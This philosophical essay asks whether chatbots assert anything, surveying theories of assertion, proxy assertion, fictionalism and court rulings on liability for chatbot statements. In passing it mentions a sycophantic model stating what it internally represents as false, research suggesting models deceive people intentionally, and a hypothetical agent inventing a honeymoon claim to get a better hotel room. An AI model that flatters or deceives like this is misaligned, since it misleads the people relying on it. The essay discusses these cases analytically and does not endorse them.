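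The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2017) lists six main accounts of assertion. The easiest for a chatbot to satisfy identifies assertions by the declarative sentences people use to make them, but a parrot can produce those sentences too. The debate about chatbots mostly concerns five accounts that are more demanding.

A traditional view is that to assert something is to express a belief. A liar has no such belief, so defenders of this view must explain what honest and dishonest assertions have in common. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kent Bach and Robert Harnish thought that both kinds of speaker intend their words to give the audience a reason to think they have the belief. Davidson suggested more simply that speakers represent themselves as believing what they assert. But in one sense an actor on stage does this too, and the audience isn't meant to conclude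 anything about the actor's beliefs.

A definition of assertion based on Grice's account of meaning requires a speaker to intend the hearer to form a belief, partly by recognising this intention. John Searle objected that speakers need only intend to be understood. For example, a suspect who repeats the same denial for hours is still asserting it, even if he has no hope of convincing the police.

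Stalnaker describes an assertion as a proposal to add something to the common ground, which is what the participants accept for the purposes of the conversation. If a chatbot says that the bridge is closed and Ana accepts this, they set aside the possibilities in which it is open, and the chatbot can discuss the detour without explaining why she needs one. But "Let's suppose the bridge is closed" has much the same effect, and Stalnaker has not tried to say what distinguishes assertion from supposition.

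Timothy Williamson thinks that a single rule distinguishes assertion from other speech acts: one must assert P only if one knows P. People who break this rule still make assertions, because the rule still applies to them. The rule would explain why "How do you know?" is a natural challenge, and why it seems wrong to tell people flatly that their lottery tickets have lost when we know only the odds. Other philosophers propose that the claim need only be true, or that the speaker need only believe it or have justification for it. Jennifer Lackey gives the example of Stella, a creationist teacher who tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus* because she recognises that the evidence supports it. Stella seems to speak properly, although she does not believe what she says and so does not know it.

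Finally, on accounts like Brandom's, to assert something is to take on a commitment. In *The definition of assertion*, Marsili calls this general idea influential and describes the commitment as one to the truth of what the speaker says. Michael Rescorla explains it as a requirement to defend the claim or retract it when challenged.

The table applies these accounts to the chatbot's statement that the bridge is closed.

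| Account | What the chatbot would need |
|---|---|
| Expressing belief | The belief that the bridge is closed, or at least the ability to have beliefs and to present itself as having this one |
| Gricean intentions | The intention that Ana believe the bridge is closed, partly because she recognises this intention |
| Common ground | A way to keep track of what it and Ana are taking for granted, and to propose a change |
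| Knowledge norm | To be the kind of speaker the norm applies to and, if it is to obey the norm, to know that the bridge is closed |
| Commitment | The ability to take responsibility for the claim, by citing the council notice if Ana challenges it and withdrawing the claim if she shows that the notice is out of date |

The common ground account is probably the easiest of these for a chatbot to satisfy, since the transcript records what has been said and models use it to interpret later messages. A chatbot can also cite the notice or withdraw its claim. But if Ana complains in a new conversation that has no record of the old one, it is unclear what still holds the commitment. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) similarly holds that language models inherit the products of human testimony without thereby becoming speakers who assume responsibility for what they say.

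### Three reasons and four objections

Williams and Bayne give three reasons to take chatbot assertion seriously. One is that chatbots seem to have the function of informing people. Companies keep running them, and people keep using them, partly because their answers are informative often enough. Many philosophers think assertion aims at truth in roughly this sense.

Another reason is that chatbots seem to do different things with words, such as asking questions, giving warnings, telling stories and stating facts. People complain when a chatbot invents a town in answer to a geography question, but not when it invents one for a story they requested. The complaint makes sense only if the chatbot presented the town as real.

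Williams and Bayne also point to how chatbots behave after they say something. We expect people who make assertions to defend them, give reasons for them, avoid contradicting them and retract them when they turn out to be unsupported. Chatbots do all this imperfectly but far better than clocks or recorded messages.

Williams and Bayne then consider four objections:

1. Understanding. Speakers must understand what they assert, and a system that learned from text may not understand words like "red".
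2. Attitudes. Speakers must be able to have beliefs and intentions.
3. Mentalising. Speakers must be able to think about what their audience believes and intends.
4. Norms. The norms of assertion must apply to the speaker.

They respond to the objection that chatbots lack understanding by arguing that understanding comes in degrees. Blind people can partly understand "red" from its connections with other words, and concepts such as addition may not depend on the senses at all. Many chatbots now also process images and sound.

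The attitudes objection goes back at least to Bernard Williams, who tied assertion to deciding what to say. In *Problems of the Self* (1973), he described a machine as making assertions and then said the word belonged in "heavy scare-quotes".

The sycophantic model that says "Sydney" while its internal states track Canberra seems to say something other than what it represents, but showing that it decided to say "Sydney" is harder. Williams and Bayne cite research by Eric Todd and colleagues on "function vectors", patterns of activation that represent a task, such as translating English into Spanish. Researchers can start or interrupt the task by changing the pattern, so Williams and Bayne suggest that the pattern may play part of the role of an intention. But the dial on a washing machine also selects a task and guides what happens next, without being an intention. To show that a model has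 an intention, researchers would also need to show that the pattern depends on the model's goals and on how it represents its situation.

### Whether a model can have intentions about minds

Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, develops the mentalising objection without denying that models have intentions. The argument runs as follows:

1. A system cannot learn about causes from statistical associations alone.
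2. Language models learn from statistical associations alone, so they do not understand causation.
3. To understand minds, one must understand causation, for example that beliefs and desires cause actions.
4. Speech acts require intentions about what an audience will believe and recognise.
5. Therefore, language models cannot perform speech acts.

The first premise comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Tiehen illustrates it with church records from Murcia, in Spain, for the years 1600 to 1836. Rain was 71% more likely on a given day if the church had prayed for it in the previous month. The economists who studied the records think that droughts explain this, because they led people to pray and usually ended in rain. If so, then in Pearl's notation

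P(rain | prayer) > P(rain), but P(rain | do(prayer)) = P(rain)

where do(prayer) means that someone makes the prayer happen whatever the weather. The correlation alone does not show whether praying brings rain.

One objection is that models do well on tests of reasoning about minds. Tiehen cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 correctly answered 93% of questions involving six levels of mental states (what one person knows that another believes a third wants, and so on), compared with 82% for people. Tiehen replies that models could answer these questions by learning associations between mental words instead of reasoning about minds. We have to infer Joanna's pain from her crying, but in a text the word "pain" is as visible as the word "crying".

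The second premise is the weakest part of the argument. Unlike a table of prayers and rainfall, most text includes reports of experiments and explicit statements about causes, such as the economists' explanation of the Murcia records. AI agents also intervene in the world and receive the results. Pearl argues that data cannot settle causes without causal assumptions, so a defender of the premise would have to show that neither the text nor the interventions supply what is missing. Tiehen acknowledges that some researchers are more optimistic about models' causal reasoning.

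Tiehen also says that regular lying or blackmail would be more convincing evidence that a system understands minds than any test score, because a system with this understanding should use it constantly to get what it wants. Tiehen accepts that a 2024 experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues is relevant, since it appears to show models deceiving people intentionally. Even without such evidence, the conclusion depends on the fourth premise. If asserting is just expressing a belief, a speaker may not need any concept of belief.

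### Whether a speaker must have something to lose

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) give the most developed version of the objection from norms. They hold that a system can assert only if its outputs have descriptive functions, meaning roughly that they are supposed to be true or informative, and the people it interacts with can sanction it. They think that models fail the first requirement after pretraining alone, because their outputs are at most supposed to be probable. Models that developers have trained further to be correct may meet it, but Butlin and Viebahn argue that these models still cannot be sanctioned.

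The sanction they have in mind is a loss of credibility. As Williams and Bayne explain, it has three conditions:

1. The audience keeps track of how credible the speaker is.
2. The speaker is sensitive to this.
3. Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Users can learn which chatbots to trust, and training on people's ratings may make a model sensitive to their judgements. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that losing credibility is bad for current chatbots. They suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious, or care about something in itself or in its environment, for the loss to be bad for it.

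To show why the third condition matters, Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a feedback button. Users press the button when a reading is wrong, and after enough presses the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It meets the first two conditions, but it does not seem to assert that the room is at 18°C. They conclude that this is because the thermometer has nothing to lose.

However, the thermometer lacks many other things too. Williams and Bayne point out that it cannot explain or defend its readings, switch from reporting to asking or joking, or understand what a temperature is. To isolate the third condition, we should change only that. Suppose each press of the button gave the thermometer a little pleasure. Losing credibility would then be bad for it, but "18°C" would still not clearly be an assertion. Conversely, a dying man who tells a passing driver that the bridge is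 out will never need anyone to believe him again, but he has surely made an assertion.

Butlin and Viebahn could reply that the dying man belongs to a community whose members generally have an interest in being believed. This reply is plausible, but it makes the requirement less strict, because someone could then assert something with nothing to lose on that occasion. It also raises the question of why membership in the community should require an interest in being believed rather than the ability to give reasons and accept corrections.

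### Cooperation and respect

Almotahari reaches a similar conclusion from Grice's idea that conversation is cooperative. A cooperative speaker has what Almotahari calls discursive respect, a disposition to give the other person's conversational goal proper weight and act accordingly. If Ana wants to know how to reach the town, a speaker with discursive respect will try to give her a true and relevant answer.

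Anyone who shows this kind of respect in a joint activity is owed respect in return. If I ask a lost stranger at a station whether they need help and walk away as they begin to answer, I treat them badly, because I started a shared task and then dropped my part of it. But Ana can close the browser tab while the chatbot is halfway through a sentence, and she owes it no apology. Since she would owe the chatbot respect if it respected her, Almotahari concludes that it does not, and so it cannot speak cooperatively. Almotahari then argues that assertion, at its best, transmits knowledge through cooperation, so a system that cannot cooperate cannot assert.

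The problem is the inference from what Ana owes the chatbot to what the chatbot is disposed to do. Almotahari suggests that we owe chatbots no respect because disrespect cannot harm them. If that is the reason, Ana would have no obligation even if the chatbot took careful account of her goal. Her freedom to close the tab would show that the chatbot cannot be harmed, but not whether it cooperates. Almotahari can answer that a disposition that creates no obligations is a different attitude from respect, but then we need a reason to think that transmitting knowledge depends on the obligations as well as the disposition.

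Almotahari also uses "assertion" as a technical term for the kind of speech that paradigmatically transmits knowledge in this way. Very young children do not make assertions in this sense, because we make allowances for them instead of expecting them to do their share. Someone who says a small child asserted something need not be disagreeing with Almotahari.

### Toddlers and proto-assertion

Williams and Bayne begin with a toddler who says "zoo!" when asked what she did today. She seems to be doing something like what her older brother does when he says that they went to the zoo. But she may only partly understand her words and may be unable to think about what her parents believe, and she does not worry about her reputation. She can still learn from a correction such as "That's not a dinosaur, that's a rhinoceros."

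Williams and Bayne call the toddler a proto-asserter. A proto-asserter has only some of the features of assertion, or has them to a limited degree, much as a child who manages a few shaky steps is not yet fully a walker. They argue that chatbots are proto-asserters too, and that most of the objections show only that chatbots have partial understanding, belief-like states that fall short of belief, and limited sensitivity to what their audience needs. They think toddlers are plausibly closer to full assertion than chatbots are.

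Mitchell Green and Jan Michel doubt that speech acts such as promising, betting and asserting can be performed in part. A couple who have booked a hall and hired a band are not partly married. Similarly, assertion may be all-or-nothing even if understanding comes in degrees. If one requirement for assertion is strictly necessary, a system that lacks it does not come closer to asserting by doing well on the others.

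The comparison with toddlers also groups very different cases together. The toddler has been to the zoo, remembers it and wants to tell her parents, but she has few words and little idea of what counts as a good reason. A chatbot can explain its evidence at length, but it may have no experiences or desires. We tend to treat the toddler's "zoo!" as early assertion partly because we know she will soon be able to say more about her trip. We don't have comparable knowledge of what a chatbot's abilities will develop into. The term "proto-asserter" is therefore most useful for summarizing which features a system has, but it does not settle which features matter most.

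### What models know about asserting

Williams and Bayne's list of features includes a grasp of the norms of assertion. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested this with a puzzle that G. E. Moore made famous. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, since it often rains without my knowing. But it would be absurd for me to assert it, apparently because asserting that it is raining presents me as believing that it is. The absurdity disappears if I am only reading the sentence aloud.

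The researchers tested twelve models, eleven with open weights and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, on sentences about 200 propositions. In a typical case, a character named Robin says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that," and the model has to say whether this makes sense. Overall, the models accepted such sentences less often than ordinary ones and more often than contradictions, as people do. Rewording the sentences generally did not make them more acceptable.

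In another version, a teacher asks Robin to read a sentence from a worksheet and add a comment. The worksheet says that the side gate is closed, and Robin says the same words as before. The table shows by how many percentage points this change of setting raised the share of "yes" answers. The models answered both with and without writing out their reasoning first.

| What Robin says | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
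|---|---|---|
| The worksheet sentence, "but I don't believe that" | +53 | +40 |
| The worksheet sentence, "but that's okay" | +6 | +15 |
| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" | −4 | +10 |

The models distinguish between a sentence that Robin asserts and one that she only reads, so the classroom setting alone does not explain the large effect in the first row.

Zheng and colleagues then asked whether the models get these answers by reasoning about the speaker. They described twelve situations and had each model rate how likely Robin was to say each of four sentences. Separately, they gave the model a sentence and had it rate how likely Robin was to be in each situation. A listener who reasons about the speaker should follow the rule

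P(situation | sentence) ∝ P(situation) × P(sentence | situation)

If Robin would never say a certain sentence in a certain situation, hearing it should rule that situation out.

The models often broke this rule. In one situation, Robin has good evidence that something is true but cannot believe it. For example, she has read the safety report on a glass walkway but still expects it to give way. Most models predicted that she would say "It is not safe" and would not say "It is safe, but I don't believe that", which fits a norm of asserting only what one believes. But when many of the same models were given the second sentence, they treated this situation as a likely source of it. With reasoning, models accepted between 27% and 58% of the situations that their own predictions had ruled out, depending on the model family. Without reasoning, they accepted between 2% and 34%.

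The Qwen models and Claude Haiku also mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers. They caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, and that larger commercial models might behave differently.

These results are about how models judge Robin's assertions, so they do not show whether the models make assertions themselves. A linguist can describe the rules of a language without speaking it, and a four-year-old who can't explain what is wrong with Moore's sentence can still assert that it is raining. The reading-aloud result supports Williams and Bayne's claim that models have some grasp of the norms, but the mismatch suggests that this grasp is not well integrated. A more direct test would use a model's own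 claims. If a model told Ana that the bridge was closed and then said it did not believe this, we could check whether it noticed the conflict and withdrew one of the statements.

### How often models answer without knowing

There is already some evidence about whether models' own answers conform to the knowledge norm. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests models on factual questions that they may decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is

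wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it does not give the right one. The lowest rates in the autumn of 2026 were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+. A year earlier, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* gave a rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro, on an earlier set of questions.

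A more accurate model is not necessarily more cautious. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, answering 68% of questions correctly. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 46, which implies that it answered about 22% of questions incorrectly. That is roughly two thirds of the questions it did not get right.

These rates are only a rough measure of conformity to the knowledge norm. A lucky guess counts as a right answer, even though the model did not know it. A wrong answer may be an honest mistake rather than a guess. If a model's sources all gave the wrong date for a battle, its answer would break the knowledge and truth norms but might satisfy the belief and justification norms. To tell guesses from mistakes, researchers would have to compare each answer with the model's confidence in it.

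How often a model answers without the relevant information does not show whether it makes assertions. A boastful person who always has an answer breaks the knowledge norm but still asserts things. A railway display that goes blank when it loses contact with the trains never shows anything it has no information about, but few people would say it follows a norm.

*The Polite Liar* (2025) assumes that the norms of assertion apply to chatbots. Its example is a model that outputs "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to a calendar. On the paper's account, the model asserts that the meeting is at three and breaks the norms because it has no justification. If Butlin and Viebahn are right, the model has not asserted anything, and its answer is a malfunction, like a wrong reading on their thermometer. The error rate would be the same either way, so we cannot use it to decide which description is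 correct.

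## Who answers for what a chatbot says

Suppose Butlin and Viebahn are right that chatbots do not assert anything. People still plan journeys around what chatbots tell them and complain when it is wrong. If Ana drives for two hours to avoid a bridge that a chatbot wrongly said was closed, she will want someone to answer for the mistake. Philosophers have two main explanations of this behaviour. One is that a person or company makes the assertion through the chatbot, which is called proxy assertion. The other, called fictionalism, is that users play a game of make-believe in which the chatbot makes assertions.

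### Speaking through a proxy

In *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, Nickel argues that a machine can compose a message for which someone else is responsible. Williams and Bayne retell Nickel's example of a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. The daughter speaks in the shop, but her father is responsible for the request. Nickel thinks law or convention can assign responsibility for a machine's speech in a similar way, though sometimes nobody may be responsible.

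Nickel also describes a case in which the people behind a machine are plainly insincere. A coffee retailer pays engineers to make a car's navigation system misstate the fastest route so that drivers pass its shops. The system is not broken, and its statement is insincere even if it has no beliefs of its own. The retailer knows roughly what the system will tell drivers and wants them to believe it.

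In *What Might Machines Mean?*, Green and Michel (2022) begin with what they call verbal signalling, which is less demanding than assertion. A tree frog's bright skin signals that the frog is poisonous, and a harmless mutant with the same colours sends a false signal. A machine can likewise signal without asserting anything if engineers designed it to convey the information in its sentences. Green and Michel explain assertion through the machine's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it speaks. A councillor's announcement that the council approves money for a bus station commits the council, even if the councillor voted against it.

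Their main example, as Williams and Bayne describe it, is a police department whose AI system issues traffic fines. The department implicitly endorses whatever fines the system issues, so it speaks through the system. Arora similarly argues that some machine statements are assertions by the people who designed or deployed the machine.

### Who the principal is

Proxy assertion requires a principal, and it works best if the principal has endorsed what the proxy says. The table applies this to three uses of chatbots.

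| Use | Likely principal | What the principal endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| An airline's service bot explains the refund policy | The airline | Having the bot answer such questions, but not this particular answer |
| A general assistant tells Ana that the bridge is closed | Unclear | At most, the developer endorsed the aim of giving accurate answers |
| An agent emails a hotel for Ana | Ana | The booking, and the wording only if she read the email |

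The service bot is much like the police system. The airline chose to have it answer customers, and a customer who asks about refunds wants to know the airline's policy. If the bot gets the policy wrong, the customer can reasonably complain that the airline said one thing and did another, just as they could if an employee at the airline's information desk had made the mistake.

Williams and Bayne think the general assistant usually has no clear principal. When it tells Ana that the bridge is closed and Ben that it is open, nobody at the company that developed it has heard of the bridge. It seems more natural to say that the company stands behind the assistant's general quality, as the maker of a compass does, than that it asserts each thing the assistant says. If the company endorsed everything the assistant says, it would have contradicted itself about the bridge.

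An AI agent has a principal, the person it acts for. Garcia-Godinez gives the ordinary example of a landlord who sells a property through an estate agent. If Ana's AI agent tells a hotel, at her request, that she will arrive at nine, she has told the hotel this through the agent. But suppose the agent falsely adds that she is on her honeymoon, to get her a better room. Ana ought to correct this when she finds out, but she has not lied, because she did not know about the claim. So a principal can be answerable for a statement even when it would be odd to call it the principal's assertion.

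### Loudspeaker or spokesperson

Williams and Bayne take a further objection from Butlin and Viebahn, which applies even when it is clear who the principal is. Someone who reads out another person's script is only a conduit, like the loudspeaker that plays the museum guide's tape. But a spokesperson with discretion has to work out what the principal thinks and put it into words. That spokesperson also makes assertions of their own about what the principal believes.

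If chatbots are conduits, the proxy-assertion account leaves out most of what distinguishes them from simpler machines. Arora's version, for instance, also counts talking clocks and thermometers as making proxy assertions. But if they are more like spokespeople, they need understanding, beliefs and intentions, which proxy assertion was supposed to make unnecessary.

However, some machines fit neither description. A supermarket scale weighs a bag of cherries and prints a price label. Nobody wrote that label in advance, and the scale has no view about what the supermarket believes, but the supermarket has quoted the customer a price because it adopted in advance whatever the scale would print. An airline could adopt its bot's answers in the same way. This reply suits accounts that treat asserting as taking on a commitment. It suits the belief account less well, because the airline may believe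 the opposite of what its bot says.

Williams and Bayne could answer that a chatbot can defend its answers, whereas supermarket scales cannot explain or withdraw a price. This is a reason to think the chatbot may be doing something of its own, which is why they prefer to call chatbots proto-asserters, but it does not show that the airline has not committed itself. A more serious problem for the proxy account is that general assistants, which people use for the widest range of questions, lack a principal.

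### Fictionalism

Mallory's account in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023) needs no principal. He holds that the outputs of existing chatbots are literally meaningless but have meaning within a game of make-believe. He takes this idea from the philosopher Kendall Walton, who studied how objects serve as props. When children pretend that the floor is lava, the real layout of the carpet determines where they must not step. An object can serve as a prop even if nobody made it for that purpose. An actor playing Brutus can use a banana as the dagger, and we could enjoy a story that cracks in a rock happened to spell out.

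On Mallory's view, a chatbot's text is a prop, and the speaker is a fictional character. His main example is ELIZA, a 1960s program that played a psychotherapist called DOCTOR. The secretary of its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, had watched him build it, but after a few exchanges with DOCTOR she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum concluded that the program could cause delusions in normal people. Mallory finds this implausible. If she had really believed she was among the first people to meet a new form of life, she would presumably have worried about switching it off at night. She was more like someone who cries at the theatre, and she wanted privacy because she was typing about personal matters.

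People can learn facts from such games. In Walton's example, someone remarks that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, and the listener learns where a real town is by imagining Italy as a boot. Mallory thinks pocket calculators work similarly. We pretend to ask the calculator a question, and we can trust its "answer" because its outputs reliably match correct arithmetic. We can pretend to ask a Ouija board a question too, but what it spells out does not depend on the facts. Someone who says "Siri says the film is on at eight" can still tell a friend when the film starts, even though the sentence is literally false.

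Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account of ersatz meaning also treats interpreting chatbots as a useful pretence. Mallory goes further in explaining how users learn from them, by comparing chatbots with instruments. However, he leaves how far users should trust a system to be determined by studying that system.

Williams and Bayne object that fictionalism puts chatbots on a par with calculators. Mallory accepts that chatbots have improved, but compares this to going from Pac-Man to modern game characters, which are more convincing without being any more real. Williams and Bayne think language models resemble human speakers more than calculators do, and not only in appearance. Mallory can accept many of the differences they have in mind. He points out that a parrot's brain may represent things even if its squawks mean nothing, so a language model could also have rich internal representations without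 its output being speech. To refute him, Williams and Bayne would have to show that these representations are connected to the model's sentences in the way speech requires.

Mallory's claim that users are pretending is easier to doubt. He argues that they must be either deluded on a vast scale or engaged in make-believe, and that make-believe is more likely. But a traveller who remarks that the departures board "says" the train is late is neither deluded nor pretending. Many people may talk about chatbots in the same relaxed way, without any opinion about whether chatbots meet the conditions for assertion.

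Fictionalism is also better at explaining why people rely on chatbots than why they demand corrections. A passenger who loses money because of an airline's bot wants the money back, and that demand is not make-believe. Mallory could say that the passenger is complaining about an unreliable prop, as one might complain about a faulty calculator. That seems right for a calculator, but the passenger will probably also say "You told me I could get a refund", which treats the bot's answer as the airline's word. Proxy assertion therefore gives the better explanation for service bots.

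### Commitments that belong to nobody

Assertions and promises create obligations to particular people. If I tell you that the bank opens on Sundays, you are entitled to expect that I have a good reason for saying so, but people I didn't tell are not. Löhr argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that chatbots seem to create such obligations when there is nobody to bear them.

Löhr imagines Alexa 2.0, a home assistant that keeps learning from its owner. The manual warns that it will make mistakes for about a year. If the owner orders chocolate through Alexa and receives socks, Amazon has to put this right, because the contract is with Amazon. But suppose Alexa agrees to turn on the oven at six, and the owner comes home to a cold dinner. Amazon's technicians find no fault and explain that the device is still learning, as the manual warned. Nobody at Amazon could have predicted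 or prevented this particular failure, and Löhr concludes that Amazon is not responsible for it. Nickel thought it absurd to hold a computer accountable for a promise, so if both are right, nobody has broken Alexa's promise to its owner.

Löhr thinks this leaves two options. We can extend the notion of responsibility to some chatbots, which he prefers, or we can conclude that chatbots do not really make promises or assertions and that we have no words for what they do. The second option may be more workable than Löhr makes it sound, because Green and Michel's notion of verbal signalling could describe what chatbots do.

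His argument also relies on conditions that apply to blame but not to commitment. If I tell you that the bank is open on Sunday and it closes without warning, you should not blame me, because I could not have predicted this, but I should still correct what I said. Similarly, Amazon cannot predict each of Alexa's mistakes, but it can predict that there will be some, and it could promise in advance to correct them or pay for the dinner. If it has not done so, there may indeed be a gap. Löhr accepts that a new law could fill such a gap, but insists that the gap existed before the law did.

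In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) draw the stronger conclusion that a machine's "assertions" can justify beliefs or actions only where people accept responsibility for them. This is hard to reconcile with how people use ordinary instruments. A hiker who finds an old thermometer in a hut can reasonably believe its reading if it has proved accurate, even if its maker went out of business long ago. The conclusion is more plausible if it means only that the hiker cannot treat the reading as someone's word. Sparrow and Flenady also warn against the opposite mistake of holding people responsible for claims they never asserted.

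### A certificate for each verdict

A March 2026 proposal would require chatbots to show the grounds for what they say, regardless of who is responsible for it. In *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, Jülich (2026) argues that an AI system in a high-stakes domain, such as law or public policy, should give a flat yes or no only if it can produce a certificate recording the claim, the evidence and the standard it applied. Auditors must be able to check the certificate, and people must have a procedure for challenging it. Unless it has an adequate certificate for exactly one of the two answers, the system must reply "Undetermined".

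The idea comes from the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that nobody is entitled to assert a mathematical statement without a construction that proves it. Brouwer would not assert that a statement is either true or false unless there was a way to determine which. Jülich applies this only to what machines may say, and does not change the ordinary notion of truth.

His example is an invented scandal in which a citizen asks a chatbot whether a cabinet secretary engaged in serious corruption over oil leases. The declared standard requires, among other things, that the secretary received a benefit worth at least $500,000 in exchange for favourable terms. If the evidence shows only that the value lies between a lower bound ℓ and an upper bound u, and the threshold is τ, the rule for this part of the question is:

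- If ℓ ≥ τ, the condition is met.
- If u < τ, the condition is not met.
- Otherwise, the condition is undetermined.

Early records put the value between $300,000 and $800,000, so it is unclear whether it meets the $500,000 threshold. No official body has yet found that the payments bought the leases. Later, a congressional committee publishes that finding, and new records narrow the range to $760,000 to $840,000. Because the other conditions are also met, the chatbot may now say that the conduct meets the standard for serious corruption. The citizen can accept the evidence and still ask who chose the threshold, and why.

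A flat denial is harder to certify because it needs evidence that excludes every way the secretary could have met the standard. Showing that one suspicious payment was innocent does not rule out others. Jülich also proves that a system with a sound certificate for a yes or no in every case would amount to a method for deciding every case. Where no such method exists, designers have to allow "Undetermined" as an answer, narrow the range of questions, or let the system give verdicts it cannot support.

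The proposal would help Ana more than an apology would. A certificate for "The bridge is closed" would cite the council notice and its date, so she could see that the notice was a week old. But the proposal depends on institutions whose reliability the certificate cannot establish. If the secretary's allies controlled the committee, its finding could still meet the declared standard. Jülich also admits that he has not solved how to identify every claim in free-flowing text, and a chatbot can imply that someone is guilty without asserting it.

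He does not assume that language models can make assertions. A certificate provides grounds for a statement, but it does not make anyone responsible for it. An airline that doesn't know why its bot said something could still accept responsibility by promising to compensate every customer the bot misled, but that promise would not supply grounds for what the bot said.

### What courts have decided

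In November 2022, after the death of a grandmother, Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website to ask about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept requests after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within that period, but Air Canada refused the refund.

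The case went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) ruled largely in Moffatt's favour. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for all the information there.

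Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, did not take reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate, and so caused a loss when Moffatt reasonably relied on it. Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and the reduced fare. With interest and fees, the total was $812.02.

The German case concerned Aesthetify, a company that offers cosmetic treatments. Its managing directors are two doctors known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. In April 2025 the chatbot on its website stated that both were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. When asked which specialist title they held, it answered "aesthetic medicine", a title that does not exist. Neither man had completed any specialist training, and the rest of the website contained no claim that they had. A consumer association sued.

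Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, so its answers did not result from any human decision. On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected this defence. According to Härting's *A chatbot gone astray*, the court attributed the answers to the company as its own conduct. The company had decided to use the chatbot and could control what it told customers. The judges noted how easily the company had stopped the false answers after the complaint, with a new instruction and a filter for the word "specialist".

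The court compared the chatbot to a contract-generating program that Germany's Federal Court of Justice had already treated as acting for the company that offered it. That program assembled passages that people had written, whereas the chatbot may have composed its own. The judges recognised this difference but did not think it mattered legally. They prohibited the false descriptions, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable violation. They left open whether a company would also be liable if a user provoked the false answer with a leading question.

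The judgment may not stand, because it was not yet final in June 2026 and the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). In the same month, DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no similar case decided by an American court. It reported that AB 316, a law California passed in 2025, prevents people who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm.

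DLA Piper suggests that courts may in effect be holding companies strictly liable for their chatbots, meaning liable however careful they were. The Canadian decision gives this limited support, since Rivers found that Air Canada had been careless. The German judgment supports it better, because the judges treated the false answers as the company's own breach whether or not it could have foreseen them, although they added that it should have foreseen them.

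### Why liability does not settle who asserted

Both decisions fit the idea that a company can speak through its service bot, but neither establishes it. A delivery company may have to pay for damage that its driver causes, and a company can likewise be liable for something it did not itself assert, whether an employee's statement or a faulty display that nobody asserted. Rivers did not need to decide which of these descriptions fit the chatbot. He did not know what kind of program Air Canada had used, because the airline had not told him, and he held that a chatbot and an ordinary web page were equivalent for his purposes. But the difference matters to a philosopher who wants to know whether the chatbot understood the question or could have defended its answer.

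People can also assert things without being legally liable for them. If a friend carelessly tells Ana that the bridge is closed, the friend has made an assertion, but Ana can rarely claim the cost of her petrol. If the law changed to make chatbot companies liable for every false answer, Ana would have someone to claim from, but the chatbot would work exactly as before.
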